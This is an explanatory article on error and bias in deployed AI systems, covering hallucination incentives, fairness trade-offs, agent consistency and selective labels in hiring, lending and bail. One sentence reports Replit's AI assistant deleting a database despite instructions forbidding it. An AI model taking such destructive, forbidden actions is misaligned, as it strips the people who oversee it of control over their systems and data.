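# Bias and unreliability in deployed AI, and why its full effect on society is still unknown

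## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort job applications, rank patients for extra care, flag benefit claims for investigation, draft legal documents and answer medical questions. Some are scoring systems, which turn facts about a person into a number or a rank. Others run on general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text on almost any subject and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Both kinds of system make mistakes and can treat some groups of people worse than others.

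How much damage this does is a separate and much harder question. The argument that nobody can yet answer it runs in three steps:

1. Deployed AI systems make errors and are biased.
2. Some of the errors and some of the bias escape detection.
3. So nobody can yet state the systems' total effect on society.

A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, settings and people around it. A good model can be part of a bad system, for instance when a firm picks a poor cut-off score or its staff ignore every warning.

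### From a wrong output to an effect on society

People who argue about AI harm often confuse a wrong output, an error rate, a harm to a person and an effect on society. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A software company sells a tool that reads job applications and marks each one "interview" or "reject". The company is the provider, the organisation that builds or serves the system. A retail chain buys the tool to screen applicants for its call centre, and a thousand people apply. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own cases.

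One of them describes her ten years of call-centre experience in words that the tool handles badly, and the tool rejects her. She would have done the job well if the chain had hired her. That fact is the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome that an output is checked against. Her rejection is a wrong output, which is a single event in a single case. Nobody at the chain knows the rejection was wrong, because she never worked there.

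An error rate describes many outputs at once. Suppose someone could learn the ground truth for all thousand applicants:

| | Tool says "interview" | Tool says "reject" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Would not | 100 | 700 | 800 |

The tool is wrong 150 times in 1,000, or 15 percent of the time. How good that is depends on the base rate, the share of cases that actually have the property the tool predicts. Here the base rate is 20 percent, so a tool that rejected every applicant would be wrong 20 percent of the time. The tool's 85 percent accuracy is therefore only five percentage points better than rejecting everyone. The accuracy figure also combines two error rates that matter to different people. The tool rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants (50 of 200) and accepts an eighth of the unsuitable ones (100 of 800).

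The 200 suitable applicants might consist of 120 people from one group and 80 from another. If the tool rejects 18 of the first group and 32 of the second, a suitable person has a 15 percent chance of rejection in the first group and a 40 percent chance in the second. This is bias, meaning a systematic difference between groups in errors or outcomes that the task does not justify. If the job required fluent Spanish, it would not be bias for Spanish speakers to get more interviews. But all 200 of these people could do the job, so the job's requirements cannot explain the gap.

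Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results across repeated runs, users and conditions. A tool that rejects an application on Monday and accepts the identical file on Tuesday is unreliable, even if it does so equally often for every group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of research on general-purpose AI, defines reliability slightly differently, as consistently performing a system's intended function under the conditions for which its makers designed it. By that definition, a tool built to find people who resemble past employees could count as perfectly reliable while still rejecting good applicants who don't resemble them.

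A harm is something that happens to a person, and you can't tell its size from the output or the error rate. If the rejected woman gets another offer the same week, she loses little. If she has been out of work for eight months and is behind on rent, she may lose her home. If a recruiter rereads the rejected applications and calls her, the wrong output does her no harm. Harm can also occur without a wrong output. If the chain decided to interview only the top 50 names, most suitable people would miss out even if the tool ranked everyone perfectly. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel traced harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", and "not individual outputs". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) calls that statement sensible but objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The panel's examples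 were targeting, amplification and behavioural design, and a hiring cut-off is a smaller decision of the same sort.

An effect on society is a change in a whole population, and it depends on things that no single deployer can see. Suppose five employers each reject a quarter of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one suitable applicant in a thousand is rejected by all five. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, and the applicant sends each the same file, the figure is one in four. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases. The second case is plausible because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through everything built on them. The effect can also include gains, because human recruiters reject suitable people too, and the tool's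 effect is the difference between what happens with it and what they would have done without it.

Organisations have two main ways to find this out. Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use, as when the chain calculates each month what share of each group gets an interview. In an audit, someone other than the system's maker examines it against a stated standard. For example, an outside firm might compare those shares with a legal threshold. Bengio and colleagues also count an organisation's internal reviews as audits, but the narrower sense is more useful here because a company that checks its own product has reasons not to look closely. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish monitoring a running system for faults from tracking its impact after release. The chain could confirm that every server works and every file is processed on time without learning how the system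 affected the woman it turned away.

### What would refute each step

The weak form of the first step, that deployed AI is sometimes wrong or biased, hardly needs defending. Bengio and colleagues list legal briefs that cite non-existent court decisions, a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist, and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Their evidence stops in December 2025 and models have improved since, so the 19 percent figure is no guide to current systems. The step is only interesting as the stronger claim that errors and bias remain common enough to matter. Refuting that claim would require measurements from systems in real use, checked against ground truth, that show errors too rare to worry about and no unjustified gaps between groups. High scores on tests before release would not be enough, because they predict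 behaviour in real use poorly. Many older safety-critical industries have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances for AI. Their 2026 edition offers little on bias because its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which did address the subject, so the evidence on bias has to come from other studies.

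The second step can be tested with a sample, even though nobody can list the errors that nobody has noticed. The chain's tool rejected 750 people, 50 of whom were suitable, so a random hundred of those rejected should contain six or seven suitable applicants. The chain could interview that hundred to find them, then check whether a complaint, a recruiter's review or a monthly report had already flagged them. If these ordinary channels had caught nearly all of them, the second step would be false for this tool, and if the same held for most tools in most fields, it would be false in general.

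The third step is the weakest logically because it does not follow from the other two. A health authority can estimate how many deaths a vaccine prevented without finding every botched injection. Similarly, researchers could in principle measure AI's effect on a population while most individual errors stayed hidden. The step therefore needs a further premise, that nobody has adequately compared how people fare with the systems now in use and how they would fare without them. A sound estimate of that difference, precise enough to tell whether the net effect is good or bad, would refute this premise.

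Researchers have begun to measure some of AI's effects on society. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. These studies provide real evidence, but only about one outcome over a few years. Bengio and colleagues conclude that for most of the risks they cover, systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited. None of this implies that the total effect, which is still unknown, is large or even negative.

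### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry predates chatbots. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, argued that societies repeatedly face the same problem with new technologies. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its social harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

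*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains the early ignorance. A young technology is still changing, and its effects only become evident once it has been turned into products, used, scaled up and integrated into social and economic life. The late difficulty comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies and practices come to depend on the first. In the hiring example, the chain lets most of its recruiters go, redesigns its application form around the tool and signs a three-year contract. By the time somebody shows that the tool rejects 40 percent of suitable applicants in one group, going back means hiring and training a new department.

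Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds the power to act. They also remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Their objection about time is stronger for AI. A provider may replace the model behind a hiring tool several times during the chain's contract. Each replacement makes earlier findings about the tool less certain, but the chain still has the same contract and form, and has not replaced the recruiters it lost. It already depends on a tool whose current version has not been studied.

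Replacing a model also makes some control easier than Collingridge's account suggests, because a provider that runs its model centrally can correct a fault for every customer with one update. Providers can't do this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall these models after release.

Much of Collingridge's book concerns ways out of the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma and rarely engage with the rest of the book. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct (he called this corrigibility), keeping a range of alternatives open, making performance tolerant of error, and deliberately limiting entrenchment. For the retail chain, this might mean keeping some recruiters and a second route into the job. Liebert and Schmidt warn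 that his criteria, applied strictly, might stop people from developing new technologies at all.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the present form of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

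The dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe clearly resembles Collingridge's, but he stressed how hard it is to change course late, whereas they stress the harm people suffer during the wait. They also see entrenchment as a risk of acting early, since a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to Collingridge's 1980 version. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. It added in a press release, summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that governments' sources often conflict and do not necessarily reflect local realities. Whether governments should act on incomplete evidence is a separate dispute.

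Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. First, developers cannot fully predict what a model will do or explain why it produced a given output. Second, companies keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, internal tests and safety problems. Market pressure and slow institutions make the dilemma worse. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws take years to write. Bengio and colleagues expect these last two problems to persist even where evidence is available. A company that faces few consequences for the harm its product does to third parties has a weak incentive to prevent it, even when the harm is well documented.

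The dilemma was framed for "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, and it applies less neatly to ordinary scoring tools. The speed of AI development hardly excuses ignorance about a tool that has done the same job for years. The retail chain could learn within months how its tool treats suitable applicants from each group, but it would have to interview some of the people the tool rejects, and it has little reason to pay for that.

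## Why errors and bias persist as AI systems improve

The retail chain could also wait for a better model, which its provider will probably offer next year. If better models make fewer mistakes and treat people more evenly, the first step of the argument describes a temporary problem. How much waiting would help depends on the kind of failure. Developers have already greatly reduced false statements, but one conflict between measures of fairness is mathematical and would remain unless predictions became perfect.

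### Why language models state falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. Three of the four researchers who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Suppose every statement in that text is true. The model will still produce some false ones, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random plausible falsehoods. The model counts as accepting an item if it gives that item a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

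error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it sorts wrongly. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements actually appear in the text. The subtracted terms, V/E and δ, are usually small. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, which makes V/E small, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if a model cannot tell true statements from false ones on a subject, it will make things up when it writes about that subject.

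Models learn spelling almost perfectly because it follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing from that text using a method from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A bigger model trained on the same text would not help, because the text would still lack the missing dates.

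This result covers only arbitrary facts, so it doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, whose titles usually appear in many places. In a follow-up paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks store such titles poorly compared with a database. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia left out.

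### Why models guess when they could abstain

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

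OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although many writers have taken the theory to mean that it is. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their lower bound applies to base models, and the company correctly says that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". But abstaining also reduces the number of right answers. In their 2026 paper,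 Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent of all questions, and right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent and right answers from 49 to 42 percent. A hospital might gladly accept fewer right answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones, but a company trying to top a public ranking by accuracy would not.

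Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering improves a model's expected score only when the answer has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. With the penalty stated, the answer-twice method raised every model's score. But without that method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Even with the penalty stated, the models' confidence was not a reliable enough guide to when they should answer.

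Newer models do much better on tests that penalise guessing. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one on which a model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong answer and scores zero for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in November 2025, when the best net score was 4.8 out of 100. Artificial Analysis recorded a best score of 33 in spring 2026 and 44 by the autumn. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scores 67.

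That model answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12 percent wrong. It answers the remaining 9 percent or so only partly or not at all. So when it does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. With a penalty of nine points per error, the same answers would score about minus 29. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon give a wrong answer in only 4 percent of the cases where they lack the right one. The questions are hard by design, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. But they show that the makers of today's best models have settled on very different amounts of guessing.

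Newer models don't always guess less than older ones. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its score to more right answers "rather than low hallucinations". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. The newer model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

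Size is a poor guide to whether a model will decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models classified 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for any that were unfamiliar. The models gave a false classification 33.6 percent of the time, with individual rates ranging from 0.5 percent for gpt-5-nano to 92 percent for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both are small models, and gpt-5-nano did better than the larger gpt-5. OpenAI argues that some small models do well because a model with no ability in Māori, for example, can easily decline a question in the language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

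Giving a model a search engine helps with facts it never learned, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing. The term "standing limitation" is too strong for language models if it means that nobody could build one that avoids false statements. It fairly describes current practice, in which users want answers and most tests reward giving them.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

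Models also make more errors in some languages than in others. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions. Newer flagship models had 57 percent higher odds of a correct answer than earlier ones, but average accuracy across all 13 models was 86.0 percent in English, 83.7 percent in Spanish and 80.0 percent in Chinese. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions in each language. The rest is bias that better training data could plausibly remove.

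Better data would not settle a dispute that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true of one tool, and that when base rates differ they generally have to be. Her result rests on an identity that links four quantities:

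FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, here the share of a group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and the tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

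| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

People who would never reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label in group A as in group B. If the court required a false positive rate of 7.5 percent in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 82.5 percent of the reoffenders in group A.

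A better model helps only partly. If the PPV rises to 0.9 and the FNR falls to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates drop to 10 and 2.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, and far fewer people are mislabeled. But the ratio is still four to one, because when PPV and FNR are equal across groups, it depends only on the base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores from 0 to 1. They considered three conditions. First, within each group, a score must equal the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, so that 30 percent of those with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Second, people who reoffend must have the same average score, y, in both groups. Third, people who do not reoffend must have the same average score, x, in both groups.

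The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have different values of p, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Better training can't remove this constraint, but not every gap between groups comes from it. If the retail chain's tool rejects suitable applicants from one group more often because it misreads how they describe their experience, a better model could fix that. Bias can also come from predicting the wrong thing, as when a health algorithm predicts cost instead of illness, and some biases have survived several generations of models for reasons unrelated to this arithmetic. The mathematics also doesn't determine which measure matters most. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false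 positive rate, while a judge reading a high score cares about the PPV. Someone has to choose between them, even in a court that uses no software.

### Accuracy without consistency

General-purpose models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks each time, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on it. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time. One always completes the same 60 percent of tasks and fails the rest, so its owner can learn which jobs to give it. The other has a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its owner can't predict which attempts will fail.

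Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

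They measure how consistent outcomes are by averaging (2s − 1)² over tasks, where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that an agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one that it completes three times in five scores 0.04. So the first of the two 60 percent agents would score 1 and the second about 0.04.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general-assistant ones. Recent models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still performed worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, though most models handled a broken tool well.

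Consistency scores can stay flat even when newer models fail less often. If an old model always fails a hard task and a new one succeeds three times in five, the consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though users are better off. But flat consistency does mean that users still can't tell from one success whether the next attempt will work. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

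Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make a model reliable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their argument will weaken if accuracy keeps rising, and models released since mid-2026 may already do better than the ones they tested. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with a single software set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. However, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, so ordinary use may be less consistent than their results suggest.

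### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in total

Even when the error rate falls steeply, the total number of errors can rise if use grows enough. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of answers wrong and people ask it a million questions a day, so it gives 100,000 wrong answers a day. If its successor gets only 1 percent wrong but people ask it 20 million questions a day, it gives 200,000 wrong answers a day.

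It is not known whether this arithmetic describes AI as a whole. Finding out would require error rates for the questions people actually ask, and tests made of deliberately hard questions don't provide them. People also give better models harder jobs, so the error rate in use can fall more slowly than the error rate on a fixed test.

How much people check an AI system's output may change even more than how much work they give it. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person, such as coding assistants whose suggestions a programmer reviews, from agents whose output takes effect directly. In their view, assistive tools spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a human reviewer can catch their mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100,000 errors a day and its users catch nine in ten, so 10,000 take effect. Its successor errs a tenth as often but does twenty times as much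 work, so it makes 200,000 errors a day. If nobody checks its output, all of them take effect, twenty times as many as before.

The volume argument can also mislead, because the number of right answers in the example rises too, from 900,000 to 19.8 million. Whether people are better off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do and on what they would have done without the model. Some would have asked a professional, others would have searched the web or guessed, and many would never have asked.

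### People make mistakes too

The strongest counterargument is that people also get things wrong. Recruiters overlook good applicants, judges misjudge defendants, and students bluff in exams. Psychologists have compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Chouldechova cites two reviews of that work. The fairness result applies to people too, since a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk is bound by the same mathematical identity as COMPAS. An AI system could be biased and often wrong and still improve on what it replaced.

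An organisation has to measure whether it does, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. The retail chain would need to give its recruiters and the tool the same applications and judge both against the same ground truth. The recruiters should be the ones who would do the screening, with their usual time per file. Comparing the tool with a panel of experts who have extra time would make it look worse than it is, and comparing it with tired temporary staff would make it look better. If the chain plans to have recruiters review the tool's choices, it should test that combination, because seeing a recommendation may change a recruiter's decision.

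The severity of errors matters as well as their number. Ten minor errors may matter less than one like the incident Rabanser and colleagues describe, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a database despite instructions forbidding it. An employer that screens job applicants with AI should compare error rates for each group of applicants. It should also run some applications through the tool twice to check that the results are consistent, which recruiters' decisions may not be either. And it should ask whether other employers use the same tool, since their mistakes would then tend to fall on the same people.

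People and models also differ in what they do when they don't know something. A good human assistant will usually say so or ask for more detail. Few people could match the 79 percent that Claude Fable 5.2 scores on questions from dozens of specialised fields, but a comparison that counts only right answers would miss this difference. Accuracy rankings reward guessing for the same reason.

In hiring, the hardest part is finding out whether rejected applicants would have done the job well, which the chain usually does not learn. If it compared only the people it hired, it would miss the good applicants it wrongly rejected, and those are the mistakes it most needs to count.

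## How missing outcomes and wrong targets hide errors

A court that wants to test a risk score on past cases has outcomes only for defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release before trial. The court can see whether a released defendant came back for the hearing, but it can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing.

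Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have one. Several of the same researchers, with Jon Kleinberg as lead author, published a 2018 study of whether algorithms could improve on judges' bail decisions. The defendants whom judges release are not a random sample, and the file may not show how they differ from the rest. A judge might release one of two people with identical records because her employer came to court to speak for her. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the evaluation data as coming from the same decision system that people want to improve.

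### What a lender knows about the people it refuses

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 36 default, so the lender can truthfully report that 94 percent of its customers repay. That figure doesn't cover the 400 people it refused. If the lender had approved everyone, defaults could have ranged from 36 (3.6 percent), if all 400 repaid, to 436 (43.6 percent), if none did. The number of wrong refusals, meaning refusals of people who would have repaid, could be anything from 0 to 400.

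More data of the same kind would not help. A lender with a million applications and the same proportions would face the same range.

Bias is just as hard to see. A common fairness test compares the share of creditworthy applicants that a lender approves in each group. If the lender calculates this share from approved applicants alone, it is always 100 percent for every group, because the calculation leaves out everyone the lender refused. The retail chain's gap between 15 and 40 percent would vanish in the same way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that, for this measure and two others, there can be a gap overall even when there is none among accepted people.

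The lender could use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but this can create a gap of its own. For the difference between two groups in the share who would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and e is how far the model overstates repayment among the refused. Suppose the lender refuses 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, and the model understates repayment by ten percentage points for refused applicants in both groups. The estimate is then off by four points, to group 1's disadvantage, even though the model's error is the same for both. With other numbers, the same error could hide a real gap.

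### Ways to narrow the range

The lender can narrow the range most easily by assuming that refused applicants are no safer on average than approved ones. At least 6 percent of the refused applicants would then have defaulted, which raises the bottom of the range from 3.6 to 6 percent but leaves the top unchanged.

A lender can get a single estimate by making a much stronger assumption, that outcomes are "missing at random". This means that applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay at the same rate whether or not the lender approved them. The lender can then use the repayment records of approved applicants to estimate how similar refused applicants would have behaved. But the assumption is false if loan officers acted on something that the file leaves out, such as an unconvincing explanation for a missed payment. The method also needs some approved applicants of every kind,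 and a lender with a strict cut-off score has none below it.

Comparing decision-makers can reveal some of these errors without any extra loans. Suppose the lender assigns applications to its officers at random, and the figures above belong to a strict officer. A lenient colleague handles another 1,000 applications, approves 800 and sees 64 defaults. Only 200 of the lenient officer's outcomes are missing, so the default rate if everyone were approved must lie between 6.4 and 26.4 percent. Because assignment is random, the strict officer's applicants would have the same default rate, apart from chance differences, so at least 736 of them would have repaid. The strict officer approved only 564 applicants who repaid, and so wrongly refused at least 172.

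Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same kind of difference to compare human decisions with a model's, in a method they call contraction. In the loan example, it would work like this:

1. Take the 800 people whom the lenient officer approved, all of whom have known outcomes.
2. Have the model rank them by risk and remove the riskiest 200.
3. Count the defaults among the remaining 600 and compare them with the strict officer's 36.

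If the count is 24, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. The comparison holds even if the officers used information that the model lacks. But it tests the lenient officer and the model together, because the model could approve only people whom the lenient officer had already approved.

Contraction fails if the hardest applications go to the most experienced officer, because the two sets of applicants are then no longer comparable. It also fails for applicants whom every officer refuses. If all officers refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, even the most lenient one has no outcomes for such people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling these gaps with the experts' shared verdict when there is reason to think they agree because of their expertise. If they agree because of a shared prejudice,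 this method would record that prejudice in the data as fact.

The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender picks 40 of the 400 and 10 of them default. The lender would then estimate that 100 of the 400 would have defaulted, which means an overall default rate of 13.6 percent and 300 wrong refusals. With only 40 loans, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 20 percent, but that is far narrower than the original range. This estimate also requires no assumptions about why the lender's officers refused people.

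The experiment would leave the lender with ten bad loans and put ten defaults on the credit records of people who might have been better off without the money. A similar experiment in bail could harm other people, so a court could hardly release a random sample of the defendants its judges consider dangerous. It might release a random sample of those who narrowly miss the threshold for release, but it would learn little about the rest.

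Some questions can be answered without the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether another tool could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates. In some cases they can construct a tool that is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This is possible because approval rates don't depend on outcomes, and if two tools refuse the same 400 people whose outcomes are missing, any difference in accuracy comes from the 600 whose outcomes the lender knows.

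Such a result could matter in court, because American law forbids an employer to use a selection procedure with a discriminatory effect if a less discriminatory one would serve its legitimate interests. But the three economists can determine the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness only if outcomes are missing at random.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A decision can change the outcome as well as hide it. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If the doctors expect no recovery and withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the forecast.

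In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57 percent), nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors limited it or another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened. Researchers have often recorded all these patients as failures to recover, so a model trained on such records largely learns to predict when doctors limited treatment.

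For each patient, Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive. They found that models which ranked the known cases about equally well could give substantially different probabilities for the unknown ones. When they trained their own model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on the known cases. A hospital that chose a model by its score on known cases would miss these differences, which affect the patients for whom the forecast matters most. The experts' estimates may also be wrong, because experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

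Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, which makes the prediction look wrong. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients who will deteriorate unless someone treats them. Doctors act on the warnings, and 70 patients stay well. In the hospital's records, those 70 warnings look like false alarms. If the doctors had ignored the tool, all 100 patients would have deteriorated and all the warnings would have looked correct.

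Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should judge a predictive system by what it changes, as well as by how well its predictions match later events. Systems with similar aims can have very different effects. The paper cites a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University that raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a randomised trial, and a dropout warning system in Wisconsin for which an observational study found weak or no effects.

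Providers often retrain a model on records that its previous version produced, which can make its errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, retold here with loans. One applicant in ten owns a home, the rest rent, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which raises owners' scores and lowers renters' scores by the same amount. The first version approves only owners, and they all repay. When the lender retrains the model on these borrowers, the weight that fits best is the largest one the software allows, which also pushes renters' scores as low as they can go. The lender's records contain no mistakes, but they lack outcomes for the 90 percent of applicants it refused, all of whom would have repaid. With those outcomes included, the best weight would have been zero.

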